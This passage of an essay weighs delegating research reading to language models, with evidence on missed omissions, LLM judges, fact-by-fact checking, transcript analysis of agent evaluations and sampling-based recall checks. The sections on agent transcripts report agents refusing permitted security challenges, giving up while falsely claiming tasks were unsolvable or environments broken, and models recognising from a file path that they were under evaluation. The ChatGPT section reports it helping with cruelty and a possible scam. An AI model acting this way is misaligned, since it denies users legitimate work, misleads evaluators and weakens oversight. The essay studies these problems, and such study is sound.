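| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 96% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 48% | 39% |

These inputs averaged 5,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what the models could take in. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle to find a single omission in a good summary.

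Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that current language models use to draw on their context. As the model processes each token, it forms a "query" and compares it with a "key" for every token in the context. The tokens whose keys match best contribute most to what the model does next. A query can match an inserted line because the line's tokens have keys, but a deleted line leaves no keys where it used to be. To notice the deletion, the model has to check each line of the original and find that nothing in the copy matches it.

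Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, Fu and colleagues inserted extra lines instead of deleting any, and three models that had done poorly on deletions scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. However, the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out to any reader in a poem or a piece of code. In the second, they marked each gap with a placeholder such as "missing line", and scores rose by 35.7% on average, as the attention explanation predicts. But the placeholders also show where to look and how many lines are missing, which would make the task easier under any explanation.

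Fu and colleagues tested models from early 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. When a document should be an exact copy, ordinary file-comparison software finds every missing line, so no model is needed. This software can't find what is missing from a summary, because a summary uses different words from its source and is supposed to leave most of it out.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues studied this harder problem in August 2026, in a companion to their audit of AI scribes. As with the audit, Composo has a commercial interest in evaluation tools, and Fox and colleagues recommend their own method. They have published their prompts, test notes and nearly all of the results.

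They started with transcripts of consultations and wrote a clean note for each, which they checked against a list of facts from the transcript. Then they made copies with a single known error in each. In 293 copies, they removed a fact, such as a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In another 202, they added something false or altered something true. An LLM judge read the transcript and one version of the note, then assessed the note.

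They tried eight designs for the judge, made by combining three choices. The judge checked only the note's accuracy or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They asked it once or averaged eight attempts. They then measured how often the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

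For added or altered content, the eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94. For omissions, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

Even those scores overstate how well the judges would do in real use, where there is no clean version to compare with. When a judge had to decide whether to flag a single note, the design with the best score for omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other designs flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

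Changing the instructions for Composo's own commercial judge helped only modestly. The original instructions said that omissions are not errors, and the judge caught 16% of omissions. With that line deleted, it caught 13%. Telling it explicitly to look for important omissions raised the share to 26%, with false alarms steady at 12%.

Fox and colleagues ran these judges without extra reasoning, to match the cost and speed of typical commercial use, so the results may understate what a careful user can get. When they let one of the plain judges reason at length, its score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Results also depended on the model, and a Gemini judge with a simple prompt caught about 20% of the omissions while flagging only 2% of the clean notes. In every comparison, the judges were still far better at spotting errors in what the note contained than at spotting omissions.

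### Checking fact by fact

An open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing to search for. Fox and colleagues therefore replaced it with many small questions that each have something definite to find. In the lamp example, the procedure would go like this:

1. A model reads the paper without seeing the summary and lists the important facts, including "14 people dropped out of the bright-lamp group".
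2. It removes duplicates and anything the paper doesn't support, and grades each remaining fact by importance.
3. For each fact, it answers a narrow question: does the summary state this?
4. If a critical fact is absent, it flags the summary and names the fact.

They tested two versions. One runs these steps separately, and the other puts the listing and checking into a single long prompt that gives the model room to reason. An automatic prompt-writing program wrote the single prompt while searching for a better judge, so they arrived at the same idea in two different ways.

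| | Omissions caught | Critical omissions caught | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 |

The single prompt and the version with separate steps both improve on the plain judges. The single prompt catches more omissions and costs about a tenth as much, but it still misses nearly two thirds of them. It also returns only a score, so a reviewer who sees a low one has to reread the whole note against the transcript. The version with separate steps gives the reviewer a specific fact to look up.

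The list of facts accounts for only part of the gain. When Fox and colleagues gave a plain judge a list but still asked for one overall score, its result for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.79. An overall score hides an omission because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the share covered by less than three points. On average, the clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and the notes with an omission covered 92.9%, a gap too small for any cut-off to separate them well.

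Suppose a hospital uses the version with separate steps to check 1,000 notes, of which 154 have an omission, the rate the same team found in its audit of scribes. The check would correctly flag 38 of those notes and wrongly flag 23 clean ones, so about 62% of its flags would be right. The other 116 notes with omissions would pass. About 12% of the notes that passed would still have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes before the check. A flag is therefore well worth following up, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a note has no omission.

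The rates changed a great deal when Fox and colleagues tested 261 notes by commercial scribes instead of these constructed notes. The version with separate steps caught 52% of the notes with a known omission but flagged 22% of those in which the audit had found nothing. The single prompt caught 85% and flagged 44%. Some of these apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the audit had missed. After Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's cut-off to suit the real notes, it caught 32% and flagged 5%. Anyone who adopts such a checker would need to adjust it using their own documents that people have already checked.

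Omissions were hardest to catch when the note stated the fact twice. When the main statement was missing but a restatement remained under another heading, the version with separate steps caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. Such an omission may do less harm because someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact, but a doctor who looks only under "Examination" will miss it.

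Fact-by-fact checking in separate steps is also poor at detecting false additions, because a note with an invented examination can still cover every fact on the list. A user of this method needs another judge to check that the source supports what the output contains, which ordinary LLM judges already do fairly well.

The test may favour the method, because Fox and colleagues built their notes in much the same way, by listing facts and checking each one. They respond that a cruder method with different prompts scored similarly on omissions. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the version with separate steps disagreed with the best plain judge. The physician agreed with the fact-by-fact verdict all ten times without knowing which method had produced it, but was also a co-author of the paper.

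The method depends on the model first extracting a good list of facts from the source. For the consultations, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down beforehand. Research papers may be harder, because in the tests by Li and colleagues, models with a general prompt found less than half of the statistical data in clinical trials. If the list leaves out a trial's dropouts, the check won't catch a summary that omits them.

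## What does a researcher lose by not reading the material?

Checking fact by fact reveals a missing fact only if a person or a model put it on the list, but someone reading the paper can notice it anyway. The insomnia researcher might open the lamp paper to confirm the number of dropouts and notice that a nurse telephoned the bright-lamp group every week but never called the dim-lamp group. The calls could explain some of the extra sleep. Her table has no column for phone calls, so she wouldn't learn about them from it even if every entry were right.

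People who favour direct reading also argue that it builds the judgement needed to spot wrong answers later, that choosing what matters is a research decision, and that authors must be able to defend what they write about their sources. Some of these arguments have much better evidence than others.

### Finding what nobody asked about

The most detailed evidence comes from tests of AI agents. In a common kind of test, the agent has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The testers report how often it succeeds, but to learn why it failed, they have to read the transcripts, which can run to dozens of pages each.

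Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of METR (an organisation that evaluates AI systems) and of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tell researchers to read some transcripts by hand before automating anything. They suggest several ways to choose them:

- Sample at random or across different lengths, since behaviour may change in longer transcripts. Read some in full, and only the start and end of others.
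- Include successes, failures, and tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results.
- Take extra examples of rare but important cases, such as conversations about a mental health crisis.
- Look for successes with suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut, and for agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

A sample full of odd cases helps researchers discover problems, but they can't use it to estimate how common those problems are. Dubois and colleagues therefore leave that estimate to a later statistical step.

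In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues found by reading transcripts that some agents were refusing key steps of the security challenges. To see how often this happened, they wrote a simple program that flagged any message containing "dangerous", "not able" or "sorry", and it found a few cases. When they went back to the transcripts, they saw that models refused in many different ways and that some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords. They don't say how many refusals the program missed, so we can't judge from this example how bad keyword searches are in general.

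They then had a model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, it reached an F1 score of 99.8% for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99% of the time. (The guide names the model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next.) So once a person had noticed and defined the refusals, a model could find them almost as well as the researcher.

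But when the team reviewed these results, they noticed that some agents were giving up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. They had to rewrite one of their four definitions to cover this. The 99.8% measured how well the model answered their question, but it did not show that the question was too narrow.

### What reading added to a study of 6,390 transcripts

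In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute applied a similar approach on a larger scale. Nine models attempted 71 security challenges ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If that were the average, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about two years of full-time work.

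The team instead read a sample of failed attempts from ten of the challenges. They then counted what they had noticed, using keyword searches, message counts and another model that labelled individual messages. The institute anonymises the nine models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5.

| Noticed while reading | How common it turned out to be |
|---|---|
| Outright refusals | About 30% of B4's attempts and 10% of B5's |
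| Warnings about the developer's usage policy | 31% of B5's attempts |
| Giving up partway, or asking the user for help | 20% to 60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 on unsolved challenges |
| Emotional or idiomatic language | About 30% of A1's messages |

B4's refusals were the most serious problem. In the affected transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The success rate counted each of those attempts as a failure to solve the challenge. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

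The team may well have found this without reading. The refusals produced a cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long, which stood out on a simple chart of transcript lengths, and anyone who opened one would have seen the cause. The habit of giving up partway would have been harder to discover from a chart, because those agents had started the task normally. Nobody repeated the analysis without the reading, so the reading's exact contribution is unknown. The institute also says its reviewers needed a stricter protocol for choosing transcripts and recording what they saw.

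Reading also helped the team decide which questions were worth paying for. Using a model to search 90 transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30. At that rate, searching the full collection would have cost about £2,000 per question. Models have become cheaper and better since then, but researchers still have to think of the questions.

### Can models notice the unexpected?

A model's output can sometimes raise the question, or at least help someone find it. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. According to Dubois and colleagues, its error messages exposed a file path containing a folder name such as "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. This could make the results misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

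Dubois and colleagues credit the discovery to Meng and colleagues, who reported it when they introduced Docent, a tool that uses models to help people analyse transcripts. Their brief account doesn't establish whether the software flagged the file path or a person spotted it while using the software. The discovery is therefore reasonable evidence that AI-assisted analysis can find a flaw that others have missed, but not that a model can do so alone.

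Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a newer version that can compare two models' scores, find where one got worse, and read the failed transcripts to explain why. The agent's report cites every run behind each claim. A researcher can use these citations to check what the agent reported, but not to find what it read and left out as unimportant.

OpenAI has gone further by searching for problems in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In the method described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then checks whether anything ChatGPT did wrong might explain it. Other models group the results into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

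Sheahan reports that users appeared unable to perceive some of the problems. The published examples give this only modest support, since in five of the seven the user had noticed the fault. One of them complained that a spreadsheet macro had deleted all their data. The other two examples are more persuasive because neither user had any reason to object. In one, ChatGPT had repeatedly helped someone who wanted to make a girl cry, and in the other it had polished a message, possibly part of a scam, asking for a gift card.

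But ChatGPT's users weren't looking for misbehaviour, and a researcher reading the same conversations would probably have noticed both problems. The stronger argument for using the models is that they reviewed millions of conversations in many languages. They also picked out differences between versions of ChatGPT, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone, without being told what to expect. People already knew about these differences, so finding them was a useful test of the method but not a discovery.

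A model can therefore also find things that nobody asked about. Reading a small sample is a good way to learn what kinds of problem exist, but a model can find rare cases that a small sample is likely to miss. If one transcript in 1,000 has a certain fault, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing it.

### Does a summary teach less than reading?

The argument about judgement requires both that people who read the material learn more than people who read a summary, and that what they learn helps them recognise mistakes. Most of the experiments test only whether people learn more.

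The largest set of experiments is by Melumad and Yun, two marketing professors who ran seven experiments with 10,462 people, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first few. In one, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. In another, 1,979 people received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single ChatGPT-style summary. This experiment matters most for the insomnia researcher because it helps separate the effect of reading a summary from the effect of getting different facts.

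People who used the summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. Their advice was shorter and more alike. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) adds that 1,501 other people, who didn't know where the advice came from, rated it less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search. The differences persisted when the summaries included web links.

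Hedrih gives the direction of these differences but not their size. They could be small, since with 1,104 people even a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, which few people would notice, would be statistically significant. The experiments also measured learning mainly through people's own reports and the advice they wrote. Participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so those with a summary may have stopped once they had enough to finish the job. A researcher whose name will be on the review has more reason to keep reading.

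Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, found no such disadvantage. They randomly assigned 194 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person listed arguments on both sides before and after the research.

| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
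| Critical reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Time spent | 5.5 minutes | 8 minutes |

The effect sizes were tiny (Cohen's f of 0.04 for new arguments and 0.02 for reasoning, where 0.1 is usually called small). But the study was designed to detect a moderate effect of 0.25, and its results are compatible with chatbot users listing anything from about 0.4 fewer new arguments to 0.8 more. The chatbot users also spent nearly 50% longer on the task, so they may have learned less per minute. People probably had little left to learn about school uniforms, and Yu and colleagues tested them immediately.

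People can learn plain facts better from a model's summary than from text written by people. In two experiments with about 2,100 Americans in total, people who read a ChatGPT summary of a historical event answered more questions about it than people who read a blog post by experts or a Wikipedia article of similar length. The difference was about half a standard deviation in both experiments. ChatGPT received the test questions and answers in advance for the blog post comparison, so that its summary would cover them, but not for the Wikipedia comparison. The ChatGPT texts had shorter sentences, which may partly explain the difference.

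These tests also took place right after the reading, and the ranking could change later. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compares people who learned from a chatbot, the web or a book. The book group did worst at first. Two weeks later, it no longer differed significantly from the web group, and its gap with the chatbot group had narrowed. Perhaps people remember more of what they had to work for, but the book group had not clearly overtaken either of the others.

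None of these experiments asked people to find errors in a model's output afterwards, so it remains mostly untested whether knowing the material helps people catch them. Indirect evidence suggests that it helps with some mistakes and not others. The emergency doctors who reviewed discharge papers for children they had treated removed most of the invented details but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

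### Students and experts

Research on students is more extensive, and much of it favours AI. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that link language model use to moderate to large gains in achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 students in total, and reports an average knowledge gain of 0.53 standard deviations.

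Results vary widely around that average. The prediction interval, which estimates what a new trial might find, runs from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. A learning aid also has a different purpose from a summary. A tutor that asks a student to explain why a trial needs a dim lamp makes her think about the trial, but she can read a finished table without doing so.

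*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than those who used traditional study methods. In another study, people who researched a topic with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but their research was shallower.

These results may not hold for experienced researchers. A sleep scientist who reads a summary of her 300th insomnia trial already knows how people usually respond to a dim lamp and how many tend to drop out. If the summary reports that a lamp added two hours of sleep a night, she will suspect an error. A student doesn't have these expectations, and she would form them by reading the papers she skips. An expert therefore probably loses less by delegating than a student does, but I know of no experiment that has compared them directly.

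A researcher may also be an expert in only part of what a paper covers. The same sleep scientist may be a beginner when a paper uses an unfamiliar statistical method, and she can't learn the method from a summary that glosses over it. Prior knowledge can also make people less critical. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people who started with strong opinions reasoned less critically with either tool, although this was an exploratory finding.

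### Deciding what matters

Dubois and colleagues changed what their scanner would count when they decided to treat giving up as a refusal. They did so because they wanted to know whether low scores reflected a lack of skill, and an agent that abandons a task may have skills it never used. Nothing in the transcripts required this decision, and a team studying persistence might have put the same behaviour in a separate category.

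The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar choice about what to call an "issue". It could include anything that affects the claims one can make about a model's abilities, or only failures that would disappear with slightly more effort from the testers. The two definitions would produce different lists from the same transcripts.

The insomnia researcher makes such decisions whenever she names a column in her table. "Sleep gained", for example, could mean the figure from the patients' diaries or the one from their wrist monitors. If she doesn't specify which, the model will choose one, and she may never learn that there was a choice.

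She could make these decisions herself and delegate only the copying, which works well if she already knows the material. If she doesn't, she has to write the definitions before she has seen the cases that would make her change them. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving the model an "other" category and asking it to explain each case it puts there. That should show her many awkward cases, but it won't help with a paper that the model wrongly puts in one of the defined categories.

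A professor who leaves all the reading to a human assistant has the same problem, so the argument applies to delegating the reading to anyone, not just to a language model. It is strongest for interpretive work. The qualitative researchers who signed the open letter against generative AI would say that deciding what matters in an interview is the analysis, so there is no mechanical step to delegate.

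### Defending what you write

Suppose an author cites the UK AI Security Institute's findings after reading only the short version. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and "another" triggered the developer's policy detector in 30%. In the full case study, both figures seem to belong to a single agent, B5. The short version also omits the most damaging result, that B4 refused in about 30% of its attempts.

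An author who relied on the short version would repeat the mistake and couldn't tell a reviewer, if asked, which model had refused most often. The institute itself produced the short version, so even a trustworthy publisher's summary may not match the full account.

Authors have always relied on work they can't fully defend. A surgeon may be unable to explain the regression in her paper, but her statistician coauthor can, because he remembers choosing the method and shares responsibility for it. If a model reviewed the trials instead and she asks why it left one out, it will generate a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with what happened. Complete logs would help her check that reason, but someone would have to read them.

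Melumad and Yun found that people who learned from summaries felt less ownership of the advice they wrote. Feeling ownership of advice is only loosely related to being able to defend it, since people can feel strongly attached to claims they don't understand.

How much an author needs to read depends on what she claims. To defend the claim that the bright lamp added 24 minutes of sleep, she needs to read the methods and results of one paper. If she writes that no trial followed patients for more than six months, she is making a claim about all 60 papers, and one overlooked trial with a longer follow-up would make it false. A model's omissions do the most harm to claims like this about what nobody has studied, and reviews often end with them.

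### Nobody reads everything anyway

The best reply to all these arguments is that researchers already skip most of what is published. They read titles, some abstracts, and a few papers in full. If a researcher would never have opened a paper, even a summary with mistakes may be an improvement, provided she treats it as a reason to open the paper and not as a substitute. The experiments on learning don't contradict this, because they compare using a summary with reading or searching, not with doing neither.

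The reply is much weaker for the 60 papers in her review. She chose them because they bear on her question, and her readers will assume that somebody read them. If she would otherwise have read them in full, she can't justify relying on summaries of them by pointing to the thousands of other papers she would have skipped.

A bolder reply is that knowing where to look can replace knowing the content. Chemists routinely look up boiling points, and lawyers look up statutes. Similarly, a researcher who can ask a model about 60 papers at any time might not need to remember what is in them.

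A researcher can ask a model instead of reading the material when she has a definite question and can check the answer quickly. If she wants the dose of a sleeping pill in a particular trial, a model that returns the dose and the page number is as useful as remembering it. This fails when she would have to read the material to know what to ask. For example, she won't ask about a nurse's phone calls unless something makes her suspect they mattered.

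It can also fail when every answer is correct. Suppose two of the 60 papers, published under different titles, report on the same 120 patients. A model could extract the data from both accurately, and she would count those patients twice in her average. Someone who read both papers might notice that they share an unusual age range or the name of a clinic. A model with both papers in its context window might also detect the overlap, especially if she asked it to look for duplicates.

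An experienced reviewer would ask whether the papers include duplicate trials, because she has come across them before. She can have a model check every paper in the collection for problems that surprised her in the past, so she can delegate more safely than a beginner can. But she learned what to check for by reading, and a student who delegates from the start will have to learn it from someone who has done the reading.

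## Which parts of the work can be handed over, and with what checks?

Even an experienced researcher has to choose which jobs to delegate. Three questions help with that choice:

1. Can she trace each output to a passage? A value with a page number is quick to confirm, but a conclusion drawn from the whole paper is not.
2. What does a missed item cost? A gap in her background reading may not matter, but a missing death in a safety review could lead doctors to prescribe a dangerous drug.
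3. Does she need to understand the material afterwards? If she will have to interpret a paper or defend what she writes about it, a correct table isn't enough.

The table applies these questions to four jobs.

| | Can she trace the output? | Cost of a miss | Must she know the material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening thousands of abstracts | Only for papers the model keeps | High, and hard to notice | Not the rejected papers |
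| Extracting 60 sample sizes | Yes | Low, because the cell is empty | Hardly |
| Summarising a central paper | Partly | High | Yes |
| Searching 10,000 patient records for a rare reaction | Only for records the model flags | Very high | Only the flagged records |

Sample sizes are the easiest to delegate. The model can quote the sentence that contains each number, and the insomnia researcher can look up all 60 quotes in 45 minutes, at 45 seconds each. She still has to specify which count the column should hold. In the lamp trial, 120 people took part and 103 finished, so a model could reasonably report either number.

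Screening is riskier, because she will probably never see a relevant abstract that the model rejects. She can ask the model to quote the sentence that rules out each paper, such as "participants were aged 13 to 17". But many abstracts are irrelevant because of what they don't mention, so there is no sentence to quote. Delegation still makes sense for thousands of abstracts if she tells the model to keep anything doubtful and estimates how many relevant abstracts it still rejects.

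She should read a central paper herself. Delegating the reading would save at most an hour or two in a project that lasts months. A model is more useful after she has written her own summary, because it can then list facts from the paper that she left out.

Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 patient records, some of which may describe people who drove while asleep after taking a new sleeping pill. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, so it makes sense to use a model. She can check any record the model flags by reading it. But if it flags nothing, she has no passage to check, and it may have missed a note that says only "woke up in a car park, no memory of leaving home".

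She can test the search by mixing in 60 records of known cases from elsewhere. If the model finds all 60, she can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of cases like those. The real cases may be harder to spot, so the planted ones should be as varied as possible.

### Choosing a model for screening

Her choice of model should also depend on how serious a miss would be. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) shows how badly accuracy can mislead when most papers are irrelevant. In one medical review, only 172 of about 4,500 abstracts were relevant. Gemma 7B rejected every abstract and was 96% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the relevant abstracts but also kept 281 irrelevant ones, so its accuracy was only 92%.

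Madeyski and colleagues suggest treating a lost relevant paper as ten times as bad as an irrelevant one that someone has to read. Gemma then has an error score of 1,720 (172 lost papers × 10), and Llama has 1,181 (90 lost papers × 10 + 281 irrelevant ones). Llama is the better choice, although it still lost more than half of the relevant papers.

In a set of 9,695 software engineering papers, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant ones. The model that scored best on a measure with the ten-to-one weighting missed only 5.8%. The choice of ten is a judgement, and more misses may be acceptable in a quick survey of a field than in a review of a drug's safety. But wherever the weighting changed which model ranked first, the change had already happened by a ratio of seven, so the exact figure may not matter much. Madeyski and colleagues also recommend sending anything the model can't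 classify to a person.

### Who works first?

People and models can divide a job in several ways. The table compares three.

| | Usually catches | Usually misses | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, person checks | Wrong values and fabrications, if the source is easy to find | Omissions and plausible mistakes | Less than doing the job by hand |
| Person first, model as second reader | The person's slips and omissions | Mistakes they both make | Slightly more than working alone |
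| Two models, person settles disagreements | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes and omissions that the models share | Least |

When Gartlehner and colleagues had a person check a model's extractions, most of the remaining errors were omissions. Human checking therefore works better for a table with fixed cells, where a gap is visible, than for an open request such as "list all the side effects".

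When a person works first and the model second, she saves no time, but the model can replace a second person. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, suggest this for rapid reviews, in which one person often screens all the abstracts. They put the risk that a lone screener excludes a relevant study at 13%.

Suppose 100 abstracts are relevant and she wrongly rejects 13. A model that keeps 90% of relevant papers would catch about 12 of the 13 if its mistakes were independent of hers. But some abstracts are so badly written that they mislead both, so it might catch only seven, and she would lose six papers instead of 13. She would have to recheck every abstract that she rejected and the model kept. The model should also screen the abstracts without seeing her decisions, since they may otherwise influence its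 own.

Using two models takes the least human time. Suppose each extracts the same 1,000 values and gets 80 wrong. Both are wrong on 30 of the values, and they give the same wrong answer on 25 of those. They therefore disagree on 105 values, including 100 that only one model gets wrong and five that they get wrong in different ways. If a person settles all 105 correctly, she has checked only about a tenth of the values, and 25 errors remain, less than a third of the number either model would have made alone. Those errors are all among the 895 values on which the models agreed, so she should check a sample of those too.

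Comparing two models can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose one model finds 20 cases of sleep-driving, the other finds 18, and 15 of the cases are the same. The second model found 15 of the first model's 20, or 75%. If its 18 cases are also 75% of the total, there are 24 cases in all. The two models found 23 between them, so about one is missing. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both tend to overlook the same oddly worded records, the number missing is higher.

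### Three levels of automation

Li and colleagues, whose models left out so much statistical data, recommend matching the amount of checking to the kind of data.

| Level | Data | Model's job | People's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable now | Study information, such as location and participants | Extract it | Glance at flagged items |
| Challenging but automatable | Study quality, such as whether patients knew their treatment | Find the relevant passages and draft an answer | Review the judgements |
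| Human judgement essential | Statistical results, such as effect sizes | Extract them with links to the source | Confirm each value |

Li and colleagues count sample sizes as statistical results, which get the most checking, though judged by the three questions they are the easiest job to delegate. Both views are reasonable, because a wrong sample size can change how much weight a trial gets in the pooled result, so somebody should check it, but the check is quick.

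The checking for study information looks too light for some reviews. Recall was about 72% to 85%, and a reviewer who glances at flagged items won't notice a gap that the model didn't flag. Study information also includes the participants' characteristics. If the insomnia researcher is reviewing treatments for older adults, the participants in the lamp trial all being over 65 could matter as much as the result.

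### How many entries should she check?

The full table for the 60 papers has 5,400 entries. At 45 seconds each, looking up all of them would take more than 67 hours, while looking up a random sample of 300 would take less than four.

If she finds no errors in the 300, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If exactly 1% of the entries were wrong, each entry she picked would have a 99% chance of being right, and all 300 would be right only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. She can approximate the upper limit for a clean sample by dividing three by the number of entries checked, which gives 1% for 300 entries and 5% for 60.

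An error rate just below 1% still allows about 50 wrong entries in the table. Whether that is acceptable depends on which entries are wrong, so she may want to check all the main results and a sample of the rest.

If 120 of the 5,400 entries are wrong, as in the example near the start, she should expect to find six or seven errors in her sample. Finding seven would suggest a true error rate between about 1% and 5%. She might then improve the prompt and run the model again, but she would need a fresh sample to test the new table.

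The 300 entries she checks have to come from the whole table. Errors cluster in badly written papers, so if she took all 300 from three or four papers, she would finish faster but learn little about the others. To estimate omissions, she also has to read some of the papers in full.

### Estimating what the model threw away

People can also use a random sample to estimate how many relevant documents a model has rejected. Suppose a model selects 1,000 of 10,000 documents, and people find that 800 of the 1,000 are relevant. They then read a random sample of 500 of the 9,000 rejected documents and find that five, or 1%, are relevant. The model therefore probably missed about 90 relevant documents (1% of 9,000), and its estimated recall is 800 out of 890, or about 90%.

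Five is a small number, so this estimate is rough. The table shows the recall figures that would be compatible with different samples.

| Rejected documents read | Relevant ones found | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 90 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 90 | 90% | 85% to 94% |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94% or more |

Reading four times as many rejected documents only about halves the range. The 1% is also meaningless without the number of relevant documents the model found. If it had found 100 instead of 800, the same 90 misses would mean a recall of 53%.

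Lawyers use this method in disclosure (called discovery in the United States), the stage of a civil case in which each side gives the other its relevant documents. A company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers often use software to select the relevant ones. They then read a random sample of the rejected emails to check for relevant ones the search missed, which is called an elusion test. If the sample contains too many relevant emails, or even one very important one, they can revise the search and repeat the test. The law generally expects a reasonable search, not a perfect one, so the two sides may argue about how much recall is enough.

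The test works the same way for keyword searches, older machine learning and language models, because it depends only on what is in the rejected pile. Lawyers can therefore estimate what a model missed without knowing how it made its decisions. They still need to run the test on their own documents, because a good result in one case is weak evidence about the next. In the medical reviews that Madeyski and colleagues examined, which involve a similar kind of selection, the share of relevant papers lost ranged from 14% to 100%, depending on the model and the review.

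Lawyers also use models to summarise depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give before a trial. An elusion test doesn't help here, because the reviewer needs to know what the model left out of a single document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) explores whether lists of short facts, called "nuggets", could help people judge such summaries. Researchers already use nuggets to score summaries automatically, much as in fact-by-fact checking.

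### When relevant documents are rare

Sampling works badly when relevant papers are rare. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 315 abstracts from their own review, then ran it on the other 8,277, of which only 34 were relevant. The model kept 31 of the relevant abstracts and about 1,120 irrelevant ones. It rejected about 7,120, which cut the reading by 86% but lost three relevant papers.

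Yamoah and colleagues knew about the three because people had already screened everything. A team without those answers might read a random 500 of the rejected abstracts, and would have about an 80% chance of finding none of the three. By the divide-by-three shortcut, finding no relevant papers in a sample of 500 means that fewer than 0.6% of the rejected abstracts are relevant. But 0.6% of 7,120 is 43 papers, more than the model found, so the sample would be compatible with any recall from about 42% to 100%.

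The team would have to read about 4,500 rejected abstracts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three, which would use up most of the time saved. It would do better to look where misses are likely. It could read rejected abstracts that another model kept, follow the references in the relevant papers, or check that the model kept papers already known to be relevant. These methods can find lost papers, but they can't show what share is still missing.

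### Rules for systematic reviews

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, issued a joint position statement in October and November 2025. It supports RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use for everyone involved in such reviews, including authors, publishers and software developers. Several people worked on both the statement and RAISE.

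Flemyng and colleagues allow review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain accountable for the results and must declare any use in which AI "makes or suggests judgements". This covers deciding which studies to include, extracting data and drafting conclusions, but generally not correcting spelling. They should name the tool and its version, explain what they used it for, give evidence that it suits their review, and report its limitations and any financial interest they have in it. They should also describe any steps they took to verify the output.

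The reasons are mostly about trust. Doctors and governments act on these reviews, and readers need to see how the authors reached their conclusions. Flemyng and colleagues worry that models are opaque and can fabricate output, and that commercial developers often say little about their products' limitations. They ask developers to publish their evaluations, and advise authors to consider independent evaluations too.

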